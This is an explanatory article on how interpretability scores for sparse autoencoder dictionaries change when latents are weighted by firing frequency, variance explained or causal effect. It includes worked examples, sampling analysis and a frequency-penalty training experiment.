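# Weighting the interpretability of sparse dictionaries by firing frequency, variance explained and causal effect

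## What does it mean to say that most latents in a dictionary are interpretable?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite those signals as a sum of parts that people can understand. Each part corresponds to one entry, called a latent, in a list called the dictionary. To show that the latents are interpretable, researchers usually have people or language models rate a sample of them, then report the share that passed or the average rating. Each latent in the sample counts equally, but latents differ greatly in how often they are active and in how much the larger network's behaviour depends on them. Most latents in a dictionary can therefore be interpretable without making most of the network's computation interpretable.

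### From neurons to latents

A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, the activation vector, at every token. In the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one component of a layer, each number is the output of a single neuron. Trying to understand the model by finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things like these.

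One likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most text, so they rarely interfere with each other. Bricken and colleagues also use a calculation to show why a neuron may become polysemantic without superposition. Their example has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes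 A with B.

An SAE looks for better units than neurons. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is that latent's activation on the current token (zero or positive), $b$ is a constant offset, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The number of latents $M$ is larger than the number of neurons. For example, Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096.

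The encoder computes the activation values, in the original design as $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$. For each latent, it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds an offset and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each value by its latent's direction and sums the results. Training minimises $\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to use few active latents on any one token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest values on each token, and a JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero.

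A good example of an interpretable latent is one in the 4,096-latent dictionary that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the latent (set it to zero), the model gave Arabic tokens a lower probability. They also searched for neurons whose 20 strongest examples included Arabic script and found only one, with a single such example.

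Many papers, including that one, call the dictionary entries "features". The word also refers to the concepts that the language model supposedly represents, and nobody knows how well the two match. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of several hundred SAEs from Google DeepMind, therefore calls the learned entries "latents".

Ratings of latents do not cover the error term $\varepsilon$. Lieberum and colleagues measure its size as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of $\varepsilon$ divided by the average squared error of always guessing the average activation. Adding $\varepsilon$ back to the reconstruction restores the original activation exactly, so researchers do this to edit latents without disturbing anything else. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, does so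 in several of its tests, because the effects of a "potentially large and destabilizing" error would otherwise mix with those of the edit.

### How often latents fire

A latent fires on a token when its activation value is above zero, and its firing frequency $p_i$, also called its density, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. The standard measure of sparsity, L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. Averages add, so L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies:

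$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) > 0]\Big] = \sum_i p_i$$

This identity means that, at a fixed L0, the average latent fires less often in a larger dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width at one position in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, all with an L0 of about 50. With 16,384 latents, the average latent fires on about one token in 330. With 524,288 latents, it fires on about one in 10,500. As expected, most of the mass in their frequency histograms shifts toward rarer firing as the dictionary grows, but a cluster of extremely frequent latents stays where it was.

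Firing frequencies vary widely around the average. They range from dead latents, which never or almost never fire, usually as an accident of training, to dense latents, which fire on more than about 10% of tokens. In *Jumping Ahead*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted frequencies over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in dictionaries of 131,072 latents. Even in the least sparse SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense. That is at most 78 per dictionary, few enough for one person to read through in an afternoon.

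### How a latent gets its mark

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment above any metric, and much later work followed their approach. A blinded annotator, one of the authors, looked at text on which a latent or neuron was active, hypothesized what it responded to, and scored the hypothesis on a rubric. The rubric covered how confident he was in the explanation, how well the activations agreed with it, how specific it was, and whether it also fit the next tokens that the latent made more likely.

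Earlier work tended to look only at the strongest activations, where a polysemantic neuron can easily look monosemantic. To avoid this, the team divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, sampled evenly across them, and scored each interval separately against the overall hypothesis. The annotator scored 412 intervals across 162 latents and neurons. The median interval of a latent scored 12, and the team subjectively regarded any score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a hypothesis.

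A gap of that size is hard to attribute to one rater's taste, but the absolute level is less certain. The sample covers a small part of one dictionary, taken from a single-layer model. The median describes intervals of activation, which occur in text at very different rates, and this matters for judging whether a latent is interpretable every time it fires. The median also doesn't show what share of latents passed.

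Human rating does not scale to thousands of latents, so Bricken and colleagues also used automated interpretability, following a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. Anthropic's Claude first saw examples of tokens on which a latent fires and wrote an explanation. Given only that explanation and new text, it then predicted how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and true values over 60 snippets of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per latent. If Claude predicted the same value throughout, the correlation was undefined and the team recorded a zero. Latents again did much better than neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same explanations to guess which next tokens a latent or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

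Predicting a value for every token is laborious, and later work mostly uses easier tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares three scoring methods. In simulation, the judging model predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token, much as described above. In detection, it decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it sees text with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. The fuzzing prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A sentence with "tight end" marked should pass, while a sentence about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked should fail, even though it is about football. In an intruder test, the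 judge gets no written explanation and has to find the one text on which the latent does not fire among several on which it does.

These choices affect the number that comes out. SAEBench uses a form of detection. For each latent the judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, sees 14 sequences: two with the strongest activations, two drawn with a preference for strong activations, and ten random ones. The score is the fraction it classifies correctly, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write as

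$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

with $y_m$ recording whether latent $i$ fires in sequence $m$ and $\hat{y}_m$ the judge's prediction. For a latent rare enough to be silent in all ten random sequences, a judge that always answered "no" would score 10 out of 14, or 71%. An average of 80% on this scale is therefore a good deal less impressive than it sounds.

In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that even an SAE with random, untrained weights got simulation scores (correlations) clearly above zero, though markedly worse than those of trained SAEs. They also had the judge predict activations on the same sequences used to write the explanation, with the true values hidden, which is an easier test than new text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes in its subtitle that pipeline choices dominate the variance in such scores. If so, percentages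 from different papers are hard to compare.

People mean several things by an interpretable latent. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists five current criteria for a unit with a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role in the computation, or it resists splitting into smaller components. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Explain-and-predict scores bear on the first three but don't measure the unit's causal role, which the paper treats as part of having a single meaning. The 2023 rubric did check which tokens a latent promotes, and in that respect it was more demanding than many of the automated tests that replaced it.

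### Which latents enter the count

Once each latent $i$ has a score $s_i$, the usual summary is the uniform score, the plain average over some set $S$ of latents:

$$U = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} s_i$$

The formula is simple, and almost the only thing to dispute in it is the choice of $S$. Before rating any latents, Bricken and colleagues removed 460 of their 4,096, or 11%. Of these, 168 were dead, firing on none of 100 million examples, and 292 were "ultralow density" latents, which fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other odd properties. The exclusion is sensible, since nobody can explain a latent that never fires, but it changes the result. If 80% of the remaining 3,636 latents were interpretable, the share would fall to 71% when the excluded latents were counted as failures. A score that weighted latents by firing frequency would barely change if the 292 rare latents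 were included, because together they fire fewer than 300 times per million tokens.

Other groups use different cutoffs. In the JumpReLU study, a latent is dead if it fires on fewer than one token in ten million. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), plots the proportion of latents that are alive over the last million tokens. A latent that fires once in five million tokens is excluded as ultralow-density under the 2023 rule, counts as live under the JumpReLU rule, and has roughly an 18% chance of firing in a window of one million tokens.

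The proportion of latents that are alive varies widely between dictionaries. In the tables of the Gated SAE paper, one baseline dictionary of 196,608 latents, trained on a late layer of Google's Gemma 7B model, has 0.57% of them alive, or about 1,100. A Gated dictionary of 131,072 latents at an earlier layer has 100% alive. If 80% of the live latents in each were interpretable, the first dictionary would have about 900 interpretable latents and the second about 105,000.

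In both DeepMind papers, people rated the interpretability of randomly chosen latents as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". For the Gated SAEs, the raters, all authors or colleagues with experience of the task, judged 150 latents from one model and 192 from another. With the answers scored 2, 1 and 0, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher than the baseline, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the study concluded that the two kinds were similarly interpretable. Its tests also weakly suggested that the raters differed from one another. For the JumpReLU comparison, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs, or five from each dictionary of 131,072. The automated part of that study covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs.

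Sampling latents with equal probability is the right design for those studies, because they asked whether the typical latent of one architecture is easier to understand than the typical latent of another. The resulting share of interpretable latents is also what a researcher needs when inspecting an arbitrary latent or looking for a rare concept, since a latent for a rare concept fires rarely. It becomes a problem when people use it to measure how much of the model they understand.

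Current benchmarks still weight latents equally. SAEBench samples 1,000 live latents from each dictionary, whose widths run from about 4,000 to 65,000. The settings that Karvonen and colleagues list for this evaluation include the sample size, text, context length and judge, but no weight for how often a latent fires or what it contributes. The resulting average describes the typical live latent, and dense latents barely affect it. At the JumpReLU study's rate of fewer than 0.06%, a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than 0.6 dense latents on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none.

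There is some direct evidence that the uniform score is a poor guide to what a dictionary can do to a model's output. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's SAEBench interpretability score with how well it could steer the model. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the text toward a chosen concept. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The study compared whole SAEs, and steering forces latents to high values, so the result does not show how much each latent matters in ordinary text.

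A uniform count of interpretable latents ignores how much each latent contributes. We can measure that contribution by how often the latent fires, how much of the activation it reconstructs, or how much the output changes when it is removed, and these measures can disagree. A latent that fires on one token in ten is active as often as 100,000 latents that each fire once in a million tokens, but a uniform count gives it 1/100,000 of their combined weight. In a JumpReLU dictionary of 131,072 latents with an L0 of 100, 75 dense latents that each fire on at least one token in ten would make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary but at least 7.5% of all firing.

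## How does the choice of weight change the score?

The uniform score gives every latent one vote. To give some latents a larger say, attach a weight $w_i$, zero or positive, to each latent and divide by the total weight:

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

As before, $s_i$ is the interpretability of latent $i$, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting every weight to 1 gives the uniform score $U$.

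The choice of weight determines what $S_w$ measures. With equal weights, it is the chance that a randomly chosen latent is interpretable. With the firing frequency $p_i$ as the weight, it is the chance that a randomly drawn firing (one latent active on one token) belongs to an interpretable latent. With share of the reconstructed activation as the weight, it is the fraction of the reconstructed signal that comes from interpretable latents. With effect on the output as the weight, it is the fraction of the dictionary's influence on the model's predictions that comes from interpretable latents.

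Having a single meaning is a property of individual latents, so a score for a whole dictionary needs a rule for combining them. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) call the choice between such rules the local-to-global aggregation problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend plotting the frequency-weighted score next to the uniformly weighted one.

A little algebra shows when the rule matters:

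$$S_w = U + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance is across latents, and $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. If interpretability does not tend to rise or fall with weight, the covariance is zero and the weighted score equals the uniform score, however uneven the weights are.

### A worked example

The dictionary in this example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. It has 10,000 latents in three groups:

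- 9,000 rare latents, each firing on one token in 10,000 ($p = 0.0001$), all interpretable
- 980 middling latents, each firing on one token in 50 ($p = 0.02$), half of them interpretable
- 20 dense latents, each firing on half of all tokens ($p = 0.5$), none interpretable

Suppose that when a latent fires, it adds a vector to the reconstruction whose squared length is 10 for a rare latent, 1 for a middling one and 4 for a dense one. Suppose also that deleting the latent on a token where it fires raises the model's prediction loss by 0.05 for a rare latent, 0.01 for a middling one and 0.002 for a dense one. Multiplying each of these values by the group's number of firings per token gives the group's total weight under that measure.

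| Weight | Rare | Middling | Dense | Total | Interpretable part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 9,000 | 980 | 20 | 10,000 | 9,000 + 490 = 9,490 | 95% |
| Firings per token | 9,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9 | 980 × 0.02 = 19.6 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 30.5 | 0.9 + 9.8 = 10.7 | 35% |
| Squared contribution per token | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 19.6 × 1 = 19.6 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 68.6 | 9 + 9.8 = 18.8 | 27% |
| Loss effect per token | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 19.6 × 0.01 = 0.196 | 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 | 0.261 | 0.045 + 0.098 = 0.143 | 55% |

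The dense latents make up 0.2% of the dictionary but account for 33% of the firings and 58% of the squared contribution, which is why the frequency and variance scores are so low. They account for only 8% of the loss effect, because deleting one of them barely changes the loss. Under effect weighting, the middling group holds 75% of the weight, and half of that group is interpretable, so the score is near one half.

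Activation is more concentrated in a few latents in this invented dictionary than in most real ones, though not wildly so. Zhang and Wang defined a latent's mean dominance as the share of the total activation on a token that it supplies, averaged over tokens. In SAEs of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and the top thirty supplied 13.0%. In some SAEs, ten latents supplied more than 30%. The corresponding figure for ten dense latents in the invented dictionary is roughly 24%.

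Latents that fire often can make up a small share of a dictionary but almost all of its firings. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, aims to keep dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, below 2% of each dictionary. Its SAEs allow 50 active latents per token, so the firing frequencies sum to 50 and fewer than 500 latents can be dense. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the narrower of its two sizes, 500 is 1.5%, so the dictionary could meet the target even if practically every firing came from a dense latent.

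### When the contributions add up

The firings row of the table needs no special assumption, because firings are events that we can count. The other two rows do.

Squared lengths add only if the vectors are at right angles, or if their overlaps cancel on average. If two latents each add a vector of length 1, at 60 degrees to each other, the squared length of the sum is 3, but the separate squared lengths add up to 2. A dictionary with more latents than the activation has dimensions cannot have all its directions at right angles. The table also measures contributions from zero, whereas variance is spread around the average, and a latent that is active half the time contributes a good deal to that average. If each latent fires at the same strength whenever it is active and we count only the spread, the 27% becomes 39%.

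The loss effects of individual latents add only if the latents don't interact. Suppose the 20 dense latents carry overlapping information, so each can stand in for the others. Deleting them one at a time then does little damage, but deleting all of them might raise the loss by 0.2 per token, compared with 0.02 in the table. Using 0.2 would lower the effect-weighted score from 55% to 32%. Deleting a latent can also lower the loss, which would give it a negative weight, so the score needs a rule for such latents.

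Weighting by variance or effect has a further problem in some models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few very large activation values put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Latents can combine to represent that direction in many ways, and each training run finds a different one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. In these models, a variance-weighted or effect-weighted score therefore depends heavily on latents that another training run would not reproduce. Delisle and Tan correct for this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction, which raised the share of top-50 latents found in both runs from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

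### Pooling firings or averaging over tokens

There are two natural ways to turn "how interpretable are the active latents?" into a number. One pools all firings from all tokens and asks what share belongs to interpretable latents, which is the frequency-weighted score. The other works out the share separately on each token and then averages over tokens. With $n(x)$ for the number of latents active on token $x$, and sums running over those active latents:

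$$S_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{i} s_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}[n(x)]} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n(x)}\sum_{i} s_i\Big]$$

Suppose half of all tokens have 10 active latents each, 9 of them interpretable, and the other half have 90 each, 27 of them interpretable. Pooling the active latents across tokens gives a score of 36%, while averaging each token's interpretable fraction gives 60%. The pooled score is lower because a token with 90 active latents counts nine times as much as a token with 10.

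The two scores agree whenever every token has the same number of active latents, as in a TopK SAE where exactly k latents fire on each token. In a JumpReLU SAE the number varies from token to token, so the scores can differ. The per-token score is undefined on a token where no latents fire.

Both fit the general formula. The per-token score uses a different weight, $w_i = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)>0]/n(x)]$. Zhang and Wang's mean dominance is also a per-token weight, but it uses the size of the activation instead of the count. It is meaningful only if the decoder directions have equal length. Otherwise, doubling a latent's activation and halving the length of its decoder direction would raise its weight without changing the reconstruction.

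The per-token average is the more natural choice for judging how well we could explain a typical token. The pooled score suits questions about the dictionary's activity as a whole. A paper that reports a "frequency-weighted" score for a JumpReLU SAE should specify which of the two it computed.

### Why a uniform sample gives a poor estimate

Papers usually estimate interpretability scores from a uniform sample of latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) evaluates 200 randomly selected latents. *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages GPT-4o's ratings of 100 latents drawn uniformly from those that pass filters on activation strength and number of contexts.

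Multiplying each rating in such a sample by the latent's firing frequency gives a poor estimate of the frequency-weighted score in the invented dictionary. Dense latents carry a third of all firings, but a uniform sample of 200 contains only 0.4 of them on average. About two samples in three contain none, and the estimate is then around 52%. It falls to around 24% with one dense latent in the sample and around 15% with two. The true value, 35%, lies between the estimates for zero and one dense latent.

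Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this loss, due to Leslie Kish, who proposed it in 1965. It divides the sample size $n$ by a factor that grows with the spread of the weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2(w)} = n\,\frac{(\bar{w})^2}{\overline{w^2}}$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the invented dictionary, the average firing frequency is 0.00305 and the average squared frequency is about 0.00054, so the factor 1 + CV² is about 58. For the frequency-weighted score, the 200 rated latents are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 equally weighted latents, and the 1,000 that SAEBench samples would be equivalent to about 17. The same 200 latents would be equivalent to only 1.2 for the variance-weighted score, but to 23 for the effect-weighted score because its weights are less concentrated.

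*Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) explains that Kish derived his formula under very restrictive assumptions, and that it can mislead when the weights are related to the quantity being measured. The paper gives the example of a sample of 50 mental health organisations, drawn with probability proportional to their number of beds, to estimate total spending. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of only 8, while a formula that accounts for how closely spending follows beds gives about 70.

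Interpretability may well be related to firing frequency, so the same caution applies here. Putting the invented dictionary's scores into the standard approximation for the error of a weighted average gives an effective sample of about 6 instead of 3.5, because the heaviest latents all score 0, which is closer to the weighted average than the formula behind the 3.5 assumes. An effective sample of 6 is still far too small, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

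The remedy is to sample latents in proportion to their weight and take an unweighted average of the ratings. Weighting the average as well would count the weight twice. With 200 draws proportional to firing frequency, the sample from the invented dictionary would include on average 66 draws of dense latents, 129 of middling ones and 6 of rare ones, and the standard error would fall to about 3.4 points. Some latents would be drawn more than once, so raters would judge only about 146 different ones.

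A team can estimate the frequency-weighted score by listing all the firings in a stretch of text and drawing from the list at random. If it instead draws a random token and then a random latent active on that token, it estimates the per-token score.

An alternative is to split the dictionary into bands by frequency and sample each band separately. Rating all 20 dense latents, 170 middling ones and 10 rare ones, then combining the bands by their share of firings, would cut the standard error to a little over 2 points. The choice of bands matters a great deal. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, sampled 150 latents in three frequency bins between the 20th and 60th percentiles. An earlier comparison had fallen in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was crisply interpretable.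 The sample suited the study's purpose of testing whether latents that are stable between training runs are easier to interpret. It could not support a frequency-weighted score for the dictionary, because it left out the 40% of latents above the 60th percentile, which must account for at least 40% of the firings and usually account for far more.

A sample drawn for one weight also gives a poor estimate under another. By Kish's formula, the 200 frequency-proportional draws would have an effective sample size of only about 7 latents for the uniform score, since so few of them are rare. A team that wants both scores should draw two samples, or rate enough latents in every band to estimate both.

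### Average scores and pass rates

So far "interpretable" has mostly meant yes or no, but real ratings are usually graded. One can summarise them by averaging the scores or by counting the latents above some threshold. Either summary can use any of the four weights, so a "frequency-weighted" figure may be a weighted average or a weighted pass rate.

The frequency-weighted average score and the frequency-weighted pass rate can differ widely. In the invented dictionary, half of the 980 middling latents are interpretable. If all 980 instead scored exactly 0.5, the frequency-weighted average would still be 35%. The frequency-weighted pass rate would be 67% with a threshold of 0.5, because every middling latent would pass, and 3% with a threshold of 0.6, because none would.

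Real ratings vary enough between latents for the choice of weight to matter. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people took the intruder test on 56 latents and were right 65% of the time on average. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The same ratings could be summarized as "65%", "a third are highly interpretable" or "six in seven are at least somewhat interpretable".

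The Boltz-1 study counts a latent as interpretable if the judge finds the intruder in at least half the trials. Guessing would succeed in one trial out of five, and even with the fewest trials in the study, a latent would pass by guessing alone less than once in a thousand tries. The threshold is less strict as a test of understanding than as a test against luck, because a latent can pass even if the judge misses the intruder in half the trials.

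Averages have a different weakness. Like SAEBench's scores, they rarely have a floor of zero. On a detection test with equal numbers of firing and silent texts, a judge who guesses gets 0.5. If the uninterpretable latents in the invented dictionary scored 0.5 instead of 0, the uniform score would be 97% and the frequency-weighted score 68%, and the gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 30. Subtracting the floor and rescaling restores the original gap, provided we know the floor.

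Even a partly random dictionary may score much higher than chance for interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines whose latent directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained SAEs 0.90. A drop of 0.05 from the uniform to the frequency-weighted score would therefore be larger than the 0.03 advantage of the trained SAEs over the baselines.

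## Are the latents that fire most often interpretable?

Weighting by firing frequency lowers a dictionary's score only if frequent latents are harder to interpret than rare ones. The tendency doesn't have to be strong. The covariance formula for a weighted score can also take this form:

$$S_w - U = r \cdot \mathrm{CV}(w) \cdot \sigma_s$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between weight and interpretability, $\mathrm{CV}(w)$ is the coefficient of variation of the weights, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the interpretability scores. In the invented dictionary, $\mathrm{CV}(w)$ is about 7.5 for firing frequency and $\sigma_s$ is 0.22, so a correlation of only −0.36 produces the 60-point gap.

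The most direct evidence about real dictionaries comes from the 2025 post in which Smith and colleagues recommended the frequency-weighted score. They set out to test whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chat model. Linear classifiers trained on raw activations did better, and this result, together with other groups' negative findings, led the team to put less effort into SAE research. They considered weighting because they wanted to compare dictionaries with different numbers of very frequent latents.

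### The case for counting firings

When a model reads a random piece of text, we would hope that most of the active latents are interpretable, and the frequency-weighted score measures how far that is true. Smith and colleagues say this hope often fails in practice. If you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, not all of the latents that activate match a crisp explanation. By the same reasoning, removing an uninterpretable latent that fires constantly improves a dictionary more than removing one that almost never fires, although both raise the uniform score equally.

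Their extreme case is a dictionary of $M$ latents for activations with $N$ dimensions, where $M$ is much larger than $N$. Suppose $N$ of the latents reconstruct the activation completely, for instance by carrying one coordinate each. The other $M - N$ each fire on one bigram, a pair of adjacent tokens such as "of the". The bigram latents are easy to explain, so the uniform score is excellent, even though these latents need not contribute anything to the reconstruction.

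Weighting by firing frequency can greatly change the score at real dictionary sizes. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers in its activation vector, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents could hold 127,488 bigram latents and 3,584 others. If every bigram latent passed and the rest failed, the unweighted score would be 97%. On any token, at most one bigram latent fires, for the pair that ends there, alongside up to 3,584 uninterpretable ones. If all the uninterpretable latents fire on every token, the frequency-weighted score is at most 0.03%.

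Readers would notice the problem with that dictionary, because its L0 would be about 3,600 and SAE papers nearly always report L0. A milder version is harder to spot. Suppose 40 unreadable latents fire on every token, and the other 131,032 are all readable, with an average of 20 firing per token. The L0 is an unremarkable 60 and the uniform score is 99.97%, but only a third of the firings belong to readable latents.

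A frequency-weighted score also depends on the text used to measure how often latents fire. Smith and colleagues used such scores to compare ways of adapting SAEs to a chat model, which gave more weight to latents that fire often in conversations. Fine-tuning SAEs that had first been trained on ordinary text gave slightly better scores than their earlier SAEs for the chat model, unless the team re-initialised some of the latents before fine-tuning. The re-initialised SAEs were still better than the earlier ones at detecting harmful requests. The team found the interpretability results hard to draw conclusions from because they depended so heavily on the dataset. A frequency-weighted score for a chat model should therefore be reported with a description of the text used to compute it.

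### Why an L0 penalty permits dense latents

Training a JumpReLU SAE with the standard L0 penalty means minimising the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies, so the average penalty over a batch of tokens is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat p_i = \lambda M\,\bar p$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$ in the batch and $\bar p$ is the average frequency across the dictionary. $M$ is fixed, so the penalty depends on the average and on nothing else about how the frequencies are distributed.

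Suppose two dictionaries each have 10,000 latents. In the first, every latent fires on 0.5% of tokens. In the second, 50 latents each fire on 80% of tokens and the other 9,950 each fire on about 0.1%. Both have an L0 of 50 and therefore the same sparsity penalty, $50\lambda$, so the training loss is lower for whichever one reconstructs the activations better.

Dense latents arise because each firing adds the same $\lambda$ to the loss, however often the latent fires. A latent is worth activating wherever it cuts the squared error by more than $\lambda$. If the activations vary strongly along some direction on nearly every token, a latent for that direction will be worth activating on almost all of them. TopK SAEs don't penalize dense latents either, since K fixes how many latents fire on a token but not whether they are the same ones each time.

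Gated SAEs use separate parts of the encoder to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. They keep the L1 penalty of the original design, which grows with the size of the activations instead of their number. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents above the 10% line than Gated SAEs do, and that these latents tend to be less interpretable.

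### Penalising the spread

A JumpReLU SAE can train with other sparsity penalties, so Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency. With $p_0$ for a chosen frequency scale, the quadratic-frequency penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat p_i + \frac{\hat p_i^{\,2}}{p_0}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second is proportional to the average squared frequency, so it rises when a few latents fire far more than the rest. The penalty is almost linear in firing frequency well below $p_0$, where the first term dominates, and almost quadratic well above it.

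The team wanted to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, so $p_0 = 0.1$ serves as an example. The penalty then rises by 1% for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand, doubles for one that fires on 10% of tokens, and becomes six times as large for one that fires on 50%. The two dictionaries with an L0 of 50 now have different penalties, about $52\lambda$ for the even one and about $370\lambda$ for the uneven one.

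Penalising only the squared frequencies would be simpler and would not require $p_0$. That penalty equals $\lambda M(\bar p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p))$, so at a fixed average it pushes all the frequencies toward the same value. The penalty for one more firing is proportional to the latent's current frequency, so it is almost zero for a rare latent, and the resulting dictionary lacks very rare latents as well as very frequent ones. The team kept the linear term because rare latents are needed to represent rare concepts.

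### What the experiment found

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT, using instruction-tuning data. They compared JumpReLU SAEs with the standard penalty, JumpReLU SAEs with the quadratic-frequency penalty at two values of $p_0$, Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs, each at several levels of sparsity.

They scored latents with a version of the explain-and-predict method. Each explanation drew on the sequences where the latent fires most strongly, examples from each quantile of activation strength, and random sequences where it doesn't fire. The judge then estimated, on a coarse scale, how strongly the latent fires on the highest-activating token of each unlabelled sequence. The score is the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true levels, so it is 1 if the judge ranks the sequences correctly and around 0 if it guesses.

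The penalty suppressed the high-frequency latents, as intended, and left the rest of the frequency histogram with much the same shape. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, which is unsurprising since training no longer optimised for L0 alone, but it still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The uniform scores showed no clear pattern. Gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better at some sparsities and the JumpReLU variants slightly worse. This is to be expected if the differences lie in the dense latents. If dense latents are as rare here as in the 2024 JumpReLU dictionaries, changing all of them from completely uninterpretable to perfectly interpretable would raise a uniform score by less than 0.001.

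The frequency-weighted scores showed a much clearer pattern, falling as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs. For the two JumpReLU versions, average interpretability fell as firing frequency rose, at every level of sparsity. The SAEs with the frequency penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, but Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

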